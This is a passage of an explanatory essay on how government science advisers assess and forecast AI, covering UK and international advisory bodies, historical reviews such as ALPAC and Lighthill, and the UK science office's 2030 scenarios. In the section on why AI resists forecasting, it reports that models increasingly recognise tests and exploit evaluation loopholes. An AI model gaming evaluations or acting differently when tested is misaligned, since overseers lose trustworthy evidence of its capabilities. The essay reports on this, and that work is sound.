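# How government science advisers assess and forecast artificial intelligence

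## Who advises governments on AI, and why is AI hard to forecast?

The Institute for Government's *Government chief scientific adviser* recounts that Winston Churchill relied on a scientific adviser during the Second World War, and that Harold Wilson appointed the UK's first cross-government chief scientific adviser, the zoologist Solly Zuckerman, in 1966. Today's government scientific advisers spend part of their time on artificial intelligence (AI), especially general-purpose AI. These models write text, program, interpret images and answer questions in most fields, whereas older systems did one job each. Ministers and legislators mostly want to know what frontier AI, the most capable of these models at any given time, will be able to do and what harm it may cause. Officials, members of parliament, academics and, increasingly, panels that many governments set up together advise them on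 these questions. Companies keep releasing new models while these advisers write, so a report can be out of date on the day it appears.

### Four kinds of adviser

A chief scientific adviser is the official who brings scientific evidence to ministers. The UK's is Angela McLean, a mathematical modeller who reports to the Prime Minister and the cabinet secretary and runs the Government Office for Science (GO-Science). GO-Science's *About us* page describes the office as operationally independent, though it is administratively part of the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Ministers can ask for a study, and the office can also start one unasked. It publishes the results under its own name, including a short introduction to AI for policymakers listed in *Research at GO-Science*. The office warns that the notes of its expert round tables "are not statements of government policy".

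Nobody has to reply to this advice. No statute defines the adviser's role, and influence depends largely on access to ministers, which varies. At a hearing in January 2025, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked departmental advisers when they had last seen a minister (transcript, *Government Chief Scientific Adviser and departmental Chief Scientific Advisers*, 2025). Chris Johnson, of the science department, had met one four days earlier. Tamsin Mather, who was covering half of the vacant defence post, had not met one since she started the previous October.

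A parliamentary committee works for the legislature. The members of a House of Commons select committee, up to eleven of them, choose their own subject, take written and oral evidence and report to the Commons in the committee's name. According to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*, the government has undertaken to reply within two months where possible, though it sometimes misses the date. Westminster Brief's *Point of Order* quotes one MP's complaint that health ministers were two months late in answering a report on cosmetic procedures. On AI, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry in October 2026. UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes how the MPs first heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then put their evidence to current representatives of both companies and of Meta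 and Google DeepMind. Some legislatures also have an office for technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely effects, whose permanent staff write for the members.

After Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026, the British government announced the abolition of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its work is passing to the Cabinet Office, the enlarged business department and the culture department, according to UK Parliament's *Machinery of government changes* (2026). The old science committee kept a remit over GO-Science alone, and no Cabinet committee now has a specific brief for science or technology, according to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026). As a result, one group of MPs is examining AI policy while another oversees the office that supplies the science advice. Ministers have also created an AI Taskforce,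 chaired by Patrick Vallance, who was chief scientific adviser before McLean, according to Civil Service World's *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce* (2026).

National academies and appointed commissions advise governments under a contract or charter. In January 2021, the US Congress passed a law ordering a study of AI's effect on the workforce from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private body that has advised the federal government since the Civil War. A committee of outside experts led by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell issued the report, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, in November 2024. Congress was not required to respond to it. ChatGPT was released almost exactly halfway between the order and the report.

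An international scientific panel is backed by many governments, but usually no single government has to respond to it. The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, started the *International AI Safety Report*. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) was published in February 2026. The report's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is ultimately responsible for the text. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback, and the writing team had full discretion over the content. The secretariat came partly from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

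### Evidence and decision

The *International AI Safety Report* makes no specific policy recommendations, and many international panels follow the same rule. They tend to borrow a phrase from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies set up in 1988. In a statement of its principles, the IPCC (2010) said it aims to provide information that is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". A later factsheet, IPCC (2018), makes clear that the rule allows projections. The UN General Assembly used nearly the same words in the *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) for the UN's own AI panel, which must give governments a yearly "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary.

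In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the political scientist Roger Pielke distinguishes four roles for science advisers. A pure scientist does research and stays out of policy. A science arbiter answers decision makers' factual questions. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to one option. An honest broker tries to clarify or widen the range of options and leaves the decision to whoever has the authority to make it. Pielke compares this last role to a travel website, which lists flights without telling anyone where to go. He objects to "stealth" advocates, who push a policy while presenting themselves as arbiters of fact, but not to advocacy itself. He thinks committees make better brokers than individuals, since no one person sees every side of a contested issue.

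The separation exists because evidence settles some disputes and not others. When a tornado is approaching, everybody wants to survive, so the forecaster's information nearly decides what to do. No amount of embryology will settle the argument over abortion, because the two sides disagree about values. Jonathan Adler adds in *Devaluing Science*, his New Atlantis review of Pielke's *The Honest Broker* (2007), that politicians have their own motive for blurring the line, because a minister who attributes an unpopular choice to the science can avoid defending it.

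AI policy mixes questions that evidence can answer with questions about values. Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025 several companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. That is a finding, but deciding how large a chance of such help is tolerable in exchange for the models' benefits to medicine and research is a judgement about values. The companies made that judgement themselves and released the models with additional safeguards.

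Critics doubt that any panel can fully separate scientific assessment from policy advice. IPCC procedures require reports to be "neutral with respect to policy", yet Pielke has accused the IPCC of stealth advocacy, which *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains as hiding assumptions in the analysis. The book chapter *Policy relevance and neutrality* starts from the difficulty that the IPCC is both a scientific and a governmental body. Choosing which subjects to cover also raises the problem of neutrality, even when a report treats each subject fairly. For their 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. They explained that uncertainty is greatest at the frontier and that other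 bodies, including the UN panel, cover the rest. The choice of scope still affects which decisions will have evidence behind them, so careful drafting cannot make it neutral.

### One question, four forms

Advisers can present the same worry to a minister in several forms, which commit them to different claims. A *forecast* is a statement about the future, with a date and usually a probability, that somebody can later score. A *scenario* is a coherent description of one possible future that planners use to test their plans, usually without attaching a probability. A *risk*, as government risk registers use the term, is a possible harm with an estimated likelihood and severity. *Deep uncertainty* means that experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. One example is the question of whether AI will make cyberattacks on hospitals much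 worse, illustrated below with invented numbers.

| Form | The question in that form | How to use the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | There is a 40% chance that before 1 January 2030 an attack run mainly by AI agents will close a British emergency department for a full day. | Wait for the date, then score it along with the adviser's other forecasts. |
| Scenario | It is 2030. Criminals rent attack agents by the hour and many hospitals still run software that nobody updates. Which services fail first? | Run the emergency plan against it and repair what breaks. |
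| Risk | Over five years there is a 1 in 50 chance of an attack that shuts a tenth of hospitals for a week, with about 200 deaths. | Rank it against floods and pandemics and share out the money. |
| Deep uncertainty | Specialists disagree on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on how to weigh a breach against the care lost if hospitals avoid AI. | Look for measures that do tolerably well whoever turns out to be right. |

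According to the Institute for Government, the UK's National Risk Register lists reasonable worst cases with at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring in the next five years. Someone therefore has to judge whether an event meets that threshold. Long records help with floods, but there is very little evidence for estimating the chance of an attack by a kind of software that did not exist three years ago. Any probability given for such an attack may only reflect deep uncertainty.

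Advisers most often deal with this difficulty by using scenarios. Bengio and colleagues describe three plausible courses for AI up to 2030: progress slows or levels off, perhaps for lack of data or energy; it continues at the current rate; or it accelerates dramatically, for instance because AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Their summary doesn't assign probabilities to the three. GO-Science also built scenarios for its work on AI. Scenarios are easier to defend than probabilities, but they are less useful to a minister who has money to prepare for only one and must choose which.

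### Why AI resists forecasting

AI is hard to forecast partly because it is a general-purpose technology, like electricity. Such technologies spread through most of the economy, and their effects depend on uses that people invent later. McLean told MPs in 2025 that asking departments how much they spend on AI is a bad question, much like asking how much they spend on statistics, because that sort of analysis runs through everything they do. A model's abilities can also improve after its release. Bengio and colleagues find that gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as refining a model for a particular task or letting it use more computing power on each answer. Tests run in January may therefore underestimate what the model can do by June.

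Progress is also uneven across tasks, or "jagged". By the time of the 2026 report, leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still struggled to count the objects in a picture or to recover from basic errors in a long piece of work. A person who does well on a hard exam will usually do well on an easy one, but this does not hold for AI models. An adviser cannot infer from a model's skill at mathematics that it can be trusted with a routine office job, or from a silly mistake that it is harmless. Some researchers therefore track one kind of work and measure how long the tasks AI can complete would take a person. By the 2026 report's figures, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. By December 2026 the strongest models were often finishing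 software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This measure can therefore change a lot between two annual reports, and it covers only programming.

AI companies hold much of the best evidence. They see how people use and misuse their models, and they have test results for models that the public has not seen. Bengio and colleagues rely on the companies' own security analyses when they state that criminals and state-associated groups are using AI in cyberattacks. They find many documented cases of scams, fraud and blackmail, but little systematic data on how common these harms are. Some of the evidence that advisers lack therefore already exists, and MPs on the business committee obtained some of it by inviting people who had left the companies.

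AI is also hard to forecast because the tests used to measure it become less useful as models improve. In 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, on which the best model at the time scored about 44%. In March 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86%, close to what the exam's designers expected of human specialists. After that, the exam could hardly distinguish a good model from a better one, and anyone using its scores to track a trend had to start again with a new test that had no history. Safety tests have begun to develop a worse problem. Bengio and colleagues write that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testing could miss a dangerous capability. This is harder to notice than a saturated exam, which can be recognised by its high scores, because a safety test's results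 can look normal even when the model has recognised the test.

### Acting early or waiting

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general form of this predicament in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society could easily change its course, but nobody yet knows which changes will be needed. By the time the harm is clear, industries, jobs and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gives the example of a British royal commission on the motor car, which early in the twentieth century thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. He expected forecasts of social effects to keep failing, so he advised choosing options that are easy to reverse and whose faults show up quickly.

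Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which governments must either act early on thin evidence or wait for good evidence and risk acting too late. Like Collingridge, they worry that a technology may become entrenched during a delay, but they also warn that a government that moves too soon can entrench an ineffective policy. That risk is a much stronger reason to attach an expiry date or a review to an early rule than to have no rule.

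Advisers cannot decide on their own authority how much evidence is enough. Adler, following Pielke, treats precaution as a strategy for handling uncertain dangers, and argues that research can inform the case for it but cannot justify it alone. An adviser can estimate how long better evidence would take to collect and what might go wrong in the meantime, but the minister has to decide whether to wait.

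The dilemma assumes that evidence improves for those who wait, which may not always be true of AI. Evidence about cars improved because accidents accumulated and people counted them, and some evidence about AI will improve as incidents come to light and researchers study them. But if models are getting better at recognising tests, the evidence from testing may get worse unless evaluators improve their methods at least as fast. A government that waits a year could then face a more capable model and have less reliable evidence of what it can do.

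## How well did official assessments of AI hold up before 2023?

American and British governments have asked outsiders for advice on AI since the 1960s, so some of that advice is old enough to check. A full check records the question each report's advisers were asked, what they predicted and recommended, what later happened to the technology and its funding, and where any mistake lay. The forecast may be wrong, the question may be so narrow that a correct answer doesn't settle the decision, or the advice may be poor even though the forecast is sound. Advisers can also be right about the methods of their own day and wrong about methods not yet invented, so it is fairer to score those two judgements separately.

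### Machine translation, 1966

By 1963 the US Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had been funding machine translation research for about a decade. They asked the National Academy of Sciences for a committee to advise them on further work. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, reported in *Language and Machines* (1966).

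The committee's assessment of the existing systems is hard to fault. It printed parts of one Russian article on space biology as translated by four programs. One program translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets", and another translated "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics". Readers of uncorrected machine translations in physics had 29 percent lower comprehension than readers of a human translation, and they read 21 percent more slowly. The Air Force's machine translations, which people corrected, cost about $36 per 1,000 Russian words in total. A government service that used freelance translators charged $16 per 1,000 English words and produced better text.

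The committee also noticed that the output from a famous demonstration in January 1954 read better than output produced ten years later. The demonstrators used short, selected sentences ("TNT is produced from coal"), and the committee called such results "deceptively encouraging".

The ALPAC report stated that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". It described a sudden breakthrough as very unlikely but gave no date, which makes the forecast hard to score. It also quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would come one day but called the timing "anybody's guess". The forecast held up well over the next ten or twenty years. The US Air Force and later the European Commission adopted a program called Systran, but mostly for rough translations that people then corrected or skimmed.

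ALPAC's weak point was the narrow question it asked, which was whether US government agencies needed machine translation. It found that they did not. One government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The committee knew that demand for one programme of free translations was five times the supply, but dismissed this because "the demand for almost any free commodity is insatiable". Later demand bore this out. In 1964 the Air Force machine translated about 103,000 words per working day. By 2016 Google's free service was translating more than 100 billion words a day, most of which nobody would have paid a translator for. A committee working for three American agencies had little reason to count the readers of such translations, or the scientists abroad who, as it remarked, needed translation more than English speakers did.

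ALPAC recommended that computational linguistics be "supported as science" and that funding also go to practical improvements in human translation, including machine aids. The academy worried that funders would notice only the criticism. In July 1966 Harvey Brooks, who chaired its science policy committee, sent the academy's president a letter to accompany the report, passing on Pierce's estimate that computational linguistics deserved $2.5 to $3 million a year.

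American funding for machine translation dried up, as the historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM. Nelson (1967), reporting for *Science*, could name only a few surviving projects, including those at the University of Texas, Georgetown University and the CIA. Hutchins (1996) notes that most funded research on language processing at the time was work on full-scale machine translation, so a verdict on translation affected nearly the whole field.

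It is uncertain how much harm the cuts did. ALPAC thought the most important result of translation research was its effect on linguistics. The field's largest by-product came in 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's general-purpose models, in a paper that tested it mainly on translation. But the transformer needed the data and computing power of the 2010s, which more grants in 1967 would not have supplied.

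### Lighthill's three categories

Britain's Science Research Council faced a growing number of grant applications in AI, and the Edinburgh group wanted an expensive American computer. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician best known for fluid dynamics, for an outsider's view. Lighthill took about two months. Agar found a bill in Lighthill's papers for thirty-nine days' work at £12.60 a day (*What is science for?*, 2020). The council published his survey with four replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

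Lighthill sorted the field into three categories. A was advanced automation, which aimed to replace people at particular tasks such as reading print, assembling products or working out chemical structures. C was computer-based research on the central nervous system, which used programs to test theories in neurobiology and psychology. B was the bridge between them, and the letter also stood for "building robots". It covered programs that copied some human ability, such as stacking blocks or playing chess, without doing a useful job. Lighthill judged A and C respectable though disappointing, but he thought that B was failing and that without it AI was not a single subject.

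Lighthill's main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has *n* options at each step and needs *r* steps to reach its goal, there are *n* to the power *r* possible paths. With 30 options and ten steps, that is about 590 trillion. Faster computers would not solve the problem, because two more steps multiply the work by 900, so a computer a thousand times faster gets only about two steps further in the same time. Programs coped only when programmers supplied heuristics, rules of thumb drawn from human experience that guide the search. Lighthill concluded that the intelligence came from the programmer, and that a general-purpose problem solver seemed "as remote as ever".

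Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that B should stand for basic research, because the area had its own aim of finding the general principles of intelligent behaviour. He wrote that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and used heuristics to deal with it. Nobody could yet say whether heuristics would work with very large stores of knowledge. But Sutherland thought British work in the area was about seven years behind the American laboratories, and he advised against spending a sum like £1 million on it at once.

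Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, mostly agreed with Lighthill and thought "artificial intelligence" too vague a label to have a policy about. But he pointed to one general principle that researchers had already found, the Hart–Nilsson–Raphael theorem, which gives the conditions under which a search guided by estimates is certain to find the shortest route. Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh was also sceptical of robots as technology and thought AI's value lay in precise, testable theories of the mind.

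The researchers Lighthill criticized most directly objected to his categories. Donald Michie, who led the work at Edinburgh, complained that B covered any experimental programming without an obvious use, so that computer chess went into B and a robot that packs parcels into A. Agar found that Michie had drawn a very similar map of the field in the 1960s, with a question mark on the bridge. John McCarthy of Stanford, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, noted that Lighthill named many authors but no specific papers. He also wrote, in a line that Agar quotes, that if the three categories were taken seriously, "most AI researchers lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately".

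Lighthill's forecasts are the easiest of these advisers' forecasts to check because he looked 25 years ahead, to about 1997, and declined to speculate beyond the end of the century.

| Lighthill's judgement in 1972 | Around 1997 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody should expect highly general systems this century. | Correct. | General-purpose models arrived around 2020. |
| Machine reading of handwritten characters "appears completely out of reach". | Wrong. Neural networks were reading handwritten bank cheques. | Phones do it. |
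| Programs can learn to recognise only a tiny spoken vocabulary. | Wrong. Shops sold dictation software for continuous speech. | Models hold spoken conversations. |
| Chess programs improve through speed and human-made rules for judging positions. | Correct. Deep Blue beat the world champion that way. | In 2017 AlphaZero, which learned by playing itself, beat the best program of the older kind. |
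| AI will split up into its fields of application. | Half right. Speech and vision had drifted apart, but AI kept its own association and conferences. | One kind of model now handles text, speech, images and code. |

Lighthill judged the prospects for general intelligence much better than the enthusiasts did. Some of his correspondents expected machines to surpass human intelligence by 2000, and Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, had declared in 1960 that machines would be able to do every human job in an organisation in "much less than 25 years". Lighthill's errors within his own period were about narrow tasks, because he underrated programs that learn from examples. Learning also explains why he was wrong in the long run. He was right about the limits of the methods he saw, but he wrongly treated them as limits on learning. The number of possibilities to search still grows as *n* to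 the power *r*, but a network trained on enough games or text can learn for itself where to look, which Lighthill thought only people could tell it.

### Did Lighthill cause the cuts?

The usual story is that Lighthill's survey brought on an "AI winter". According to the archive that reproduces the *Lighthill Report*, the survey caused a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. Large-scale support returned only after a review meeting in September 1982, and the meeting's findings fed into the government's Alvey programme.

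It is unclear whether the council decided to cut funding before or after Lighthill's assessment. Agar shows that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, although the study was supposed to be independent. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) adds that the council was worried about costs. Haigh goes further and writes that the council commissioned the survey specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. If so, the decision came first. The published report doesn't settle this, because Lighthill removed every specific comment on British research and offered no costed recommendations. It does show a general preference for research tied closely to a practical problem, which Agar traces through Lighthill's whole career. Lighthill himself claimed in 1982 that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, partly because the university could then sideline Michie.

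The case that Lighthill's report caused an AI winter is weak outside Britain. In 1973 the US Congress barred the Pentagon's research agency from funding work without a direct military use, for reasons that had more to do with Vietnam than with Lighthill. Haigh found that membership of SIGART, the AI group of the main American computing society, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, the supposed depth of the winter. Membership doesn't measure funding, and Haigh allows that the few elite laboratories may have suffered, but this growth doesn't fit a worldwide collapse. The most defensible reading is that the report gave British funders a respectable reason to do what some of them already wanted to do.

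### "At least decades", 2016

In October 2016 the National Science and Technology Council, a body of senior officials in the Obama White House, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. After a series of public workshops, the council's Committee on Technology surveyed the state of AI and the policy questions it raised. The committee defined general AI as a notional future system at least as advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, and forecast that "General AI will not be achieved for at least decades".

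The committee attributed this view to "the private-sector expert community" and concurred, without making an estimate of its own. Elsewhere it stated the view more sharply, calling broad, human-level machine intelligence very unlikely within 20 years, that is, by 2036. Yet it also cited a survey of AI researchers in which half the respondents gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040. The two statements are hard to reconcile. If "very unlikely" means a chance of 10 percent or less, a respondent who gave even odds by 2040 could agree with the committee only by assigning at least 40 percentage points to the four years after 2036.

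Ten years on, the forecast has not strictly failed. As of late 2026, AI systems have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades and can handle long programming jobs, but they still can't match a professional at most kinds of paid freelance work, so they don't meet the committee's definition. Even so, "very unlikely" by 2036 now looks far too confident. The committee had good grounds for caution, since it recalled Simon's failed prediction about chess and the early optimism about translation. It was right that machines would pass human performance on more and more separate tasks, but it did not foresee that one model would soon do so many of them.

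The advice depended on the forecast more than the committee admitted. The committee held that long-term worries about general AI should have little effect on current policy, because the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the worries were justified. That is reasonable if general AI is several decades away, since research on safety and security helps either way. But if the government expects very capable systems within a few years, the worries should affect policy, because it has reason to test models before release and protect them from theft.

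The most useful recommendation was less prominent. The committee asked companies to keep the government informed about progress and any milestones they expected to reach soon, but nothing required them to. An executive order first required developers to report on their most powerful models in October 2023, and the next administration revoked it in January 2025.

### Mundane risks, 2018

The House of Lords appointed a select committee in June 2017, chaired by Lord Clement-Jones, to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in AI. In its April 2018 report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, the committee judged that many of the hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality" and that the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane". This was an implicit forecast, although the committee made no dated predictions of what AI would be able to do.

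Much of this was fair. The peers warned about criminal misuse, biased decisions and the concentration of data in a few large companies, all of which became real problems. They also proposed a code of five principles, including that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. But they wrongly set mundane risks against extreme ones, as if policymakers could deal with the first and treat the second as fiction. OpenAI released its first GPT model two months later. Eight years after that, MPs were taking evidence on AI security from people who had left the leading companies.

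On regulation, the peers thought a blanket AI law inappropriate "at this stage" and preferred to rely on existing regulators in each sector. The government's 2023 white paper took much the same approach, with five principles for those regulators to apply. This works for a program that reads X-rays, since a medical regulator already exists. It works badly for a general-purpose model, because people use the same system in every sector and no sector regulator is responsible for the company that trains it. If this advice was a mistake, it came from picturing AI as a set of separate tools. The advice was provisional, though, and a later government could have revisited the question sooner.

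### Optimism or pessimism?

All four reports leaned toward underestimating AI, and none promised too much. ALPAC undervalued what machine translation would become, Lighthill underrated learning, and the White House committee and the Lords both treated very general AI as remote. The reputation of AI forecasts for over-optimism comes mostly from researchers like Simon, and the advisers were partly reacting against them, the White House committee explicitly so. Advisers who have seen earlier promises fail learn to discount new ones, which serves them well until the methods change.

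Four cases are weak evidence, though. If over- and underestimates were equally likely and the reports independent, all four would err in the same direction one time in eight by chance. The reports are not independent, since the later advisers knew about the earlier disappointments, and the 2016 forecast still has ten years to run. The sample is also skewed, because historians remember ALPAC and Lighthill for the budget cuts that followed them and are less likely to remember a hopeful report that led to a modest programme.

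One such report appears in an appendix to ALPAC's *Language and Machines*. In December 1962 a committee of the US Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board recommended a machine to translate at least 100,000 words of Russian a day. By the summer of 1964 the Air Force had one that met the target. ALPAC found the results slow and expensive, and called them "not very good translations".

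## How did the UK chief scientific adviser's office assess AI, and what did it revise?

GO-Science, the chief scientific adviser's office, has assessed frontier AI twice within three years, and its second report lists what it changed. Readers can therefore check its judgements against events and against each other. ALPAC, Lighthill and the White House committee each published one report and never revised it.

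The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) worked on its assessment from April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, until September, in preparation for the AI Safety Summit that November. Staff read the research and consulted more than 50 experts, "often with unreasonable deadlines", including the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. In October 2023, GO-Science published a discussion paper, *Future risks of frontier AI*, with short versions of five scenarios for 2030, and promised a fuller report "shortly". That report, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), is dated January 2024 on its cover, but GO-Science published it on 28 April 2025. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced it on 15 June 2026.

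### What the office expected in 2023

The 2023 paper mostly describes what models could do at the time, and the description was sound. AutoGPT was the best-known attempt at an autonomous agent, a program that pursues a goal through many steps without supervision. It split a goal into sub-tasks and used tools on the internet to carry them out. An unverified blog credited it with building an app, while other users found that it often got stuck in a loop of asking and answering its own questions. GO-Science thought agents needed substantial research before they could manage more than basic tasks. It said they needed better infrastructure, connections to online tools, accuracy, planning, a working memory and the ability to correct their own mistakes.

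Developers later worked through much of that list. By 2026, GO-Science described models that reason before they act, models with memory, and over 1,000 public interfaces that connect agents to outside tools. It also cited METR's estimate that agents could succeed about half the time at programming tasks that take a person 12 hours.

The 2023 list gave no dates except for planning. GO-Science expected systems with better planning and memory to appear before 2024, based on press reports about Google's Gemini model. Google released Gemini in December 2023, but the big step came in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem before answering. The forecast was about nine months early, which is close by the standards of this field.

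In mathematics, by contrast, GO-Science reported the right direction of progress but gave no hint of how far it would go. GPT-4 had scored in the top 11 percent on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American university entrance test, but in the bottom 20 percent on the AMC 10, a harder school competition. GO-Science also noted that models sometimes failed on very simple problems. It listed the ability to "solve more complex mathematics" among the improvements that some experts expected, which a reader in 2023 could fairly have taken to mean a better score on the AMC 10. Within three years, AI systems had reached Olympiad gold-medal standard and were solving long-open problems.

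The paper's expectations about competition have a mixed record. Most of the experts thought that open-source models, which anyone can download and alter, would not catch up with the leading companies. They still lag, but GO-Science put the gap in 2026 at around three months, which it considered important to competing companies but hardly at all to society. The office had suggested Amazon and Apple as possible newcomers to the frontier, but it was the Chinese company DeepSeek that upset the market in January 2025, with a model trained at a fraction of the usual cost. GO-Science had recognised that methods needing much less computing power could change who competes.

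The experts' predictions for when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never, though the paper noted that they were not a representative sample. Several people at the leading companies thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years. Earlier surveys had estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by dates ranging from 2040 to 2068. A range that includes "never" cannot turn out wrong, so it gives ministers nothing to plan with. GO-Science sensibly concluded that a focus on AGI might not be productive, because a model can be dangerous or disruptive while still lagging behind people at some tasks. The office repeated that advice in 2026, but it also wrote that systems close to human level were likely in certain strategic domains within a few years, a much firmer forecast than it had made before.

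GO-Science was wary of quantitative forecasting in general, calling it "a limited tool" because it rests on assumptions, often draws on a narrow pool of experts, and leaves out factors such as regulation, public acceptance and what people might achieve by combining several AI systems. These points are fair, but most of them also apply to scenarios, which rest on assumptions and on the views of the experts who attended the workshop. Unlike numerical forecasts, scenarios also can't be scored for accuracy.

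By 2026 the office was using trend figures as evidence, but it had not reconciled them. In the introduction, GO-Science reports that the length of programming tasks AI can complete rose from 4 minutes to 12 hours in 23 months, a doubling about every three months. In an annex, it gives the doubling time as seven months. At that rate, the length would have risen from 4 minutes to only about 40 minutes over the same period.

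### From 32 futures to five

The scenarios came from expert workshops combined with general morphological analysis, a method the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s for complex problems that can't be expressed in equations. The analyst lists the important variables, gives each a few possible values, and discards combinations that contradict themselves.

GO-Science began with 27 uncertain factors, from the supply of computer chips to public sentiment, and grouped them into five "critical uncertainties", meaning factors that are both important and hard to predict:

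- capability
- ownership, access and constraints
- safety
- level and distribution of use
- geopolitical context

For each of five uncertainties, the office wrote down two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. For capability, the low outcome was systems that respond only when a person asks, under human oversight, and the high outcome was an early AGI that sets its own goals and improves itself. The office admitted that using two outcomes was an "unrealistically binary simplification", but it kept the number of possible futures to 32 (2^5), which was manageable.

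The next step was to test each outcome against those on the other axes. Five axes make ten pairs, each with four combinations of outcomes, so there are 40 combinations to judge. Rejecting one removes eight futures, because the other three axes can still take any of their 2^3 = 8 combinations. In an invented example, if the experts decided that people would never make wide use of unsafe AI, every future with both low safety and high use would be removed, whatever it assumed about capability, access and geopolitics. Different rejections can remove some of the same futures, but four that link the five axes in a chain, with each rejected combination sharing one outcome with the next, leave only 13 of the 32 futures.

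The office ended up with thirteen, but its method chapter does not name the pairs it rejected. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the exercise or check whether a pair that seemed absurd in 2023 still does. Testing factors in pairs also misses contradictions that appear only when three are combined.

Experts then voted on the 13, and the office kept the five that seemed "sufficiently diverse and interesting". The selection favoured variety, so the five were not meant to be the most probable futures. In the last stage, staff wrote a narrative for each scenario, restored the detail that the two-way axes had left out, and scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every axis. Over 70 people contributed to the paper and the report combined.

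The office also paid a research company, Thinks, to show the scenarios to members of the public, though on a smaller scale than it wanted. Participants cared more about safety than capability, and found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities. These responses may reflect the scenarios as much as the public's views, because GO-Science had deliberately left out any largely benign future.

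### Published fifteen months late

Digital Policy Alert's *Government Office for Science published AI 2030 Scenarios report* confirms that the report was published on 28 April 2025, about 15 months after the date on its cover and 19 months after the research ended. The office's 2026 edition gives the years in which the report was written and published but does not explain the gap. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) dates the first set of scenarios to 2023, which is wrong for the full report but right for the short narratives in the October paper.

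The delay mattered less because anyone could read the stories before the summit. But outsiders had to wait for the account of the method, the table of scores and most of the evidence, which they would have needed to criticise the work. The delay also held back the report's warning that some of it might "soon become dated".

Some of it was out of date by April 2025. In the lowest scenario, "AI Disappoints", AI systems in 2030 still struggle with multi-step reasoning and high-quality video, but companies were by then selling reasoning models and video generators that did both tolerably well. The web versions of both documents are marked "Updated 28 April 2025", although the text describes the models of October 2023, so an official reading quickly could easily take its description of GPT-4's weaknesses as current.

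The office was much quicker the second time. The most recent task-length figure in the 2026 edition dates from February, four months before publication.

### The 2026 edition

GO-Science rewrote the evidence for the new edition but kept most of the framework. Peer reviewers had pointed out that the old use axis mixed up how widely people use AI with what happens to their jobs, so GO-Science made labour displacement a sixth uncertainty. It also changed "safety" to "security" and moved shortages of data and computing power from the access axis to the capability axis.

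Each axis now has a five-point scale with a written description at either end. Six axes with five points each give 15,625 possible combinations, and 375 pairs of scores to test against each other. The office says it used the same methodology as before, but it describes narrowing 32 to 13 to five only for the original set. Four of the new scenarios are reworked versions of old ones.

The five scenarios follow three courses for AI capability. In two of them progress slows:

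- *Slow Burn*: businesses adopt AI at about the pace of electrification in the early twentieth century, a market correction in 2028 drags on growth, and defences mostly keep up with attackers.
- *Open Frontier*: capability is the same, but models that anyone can download nearly match the best, criminals and hostile states use them freely, and operators sometimes lose control of systems.

In two more, progress continues at the current rate until AI can do most of what a remote worker does:

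- *Augmented Growth*: people stay involved in most tasks, wages rise and unemployment stays stable.
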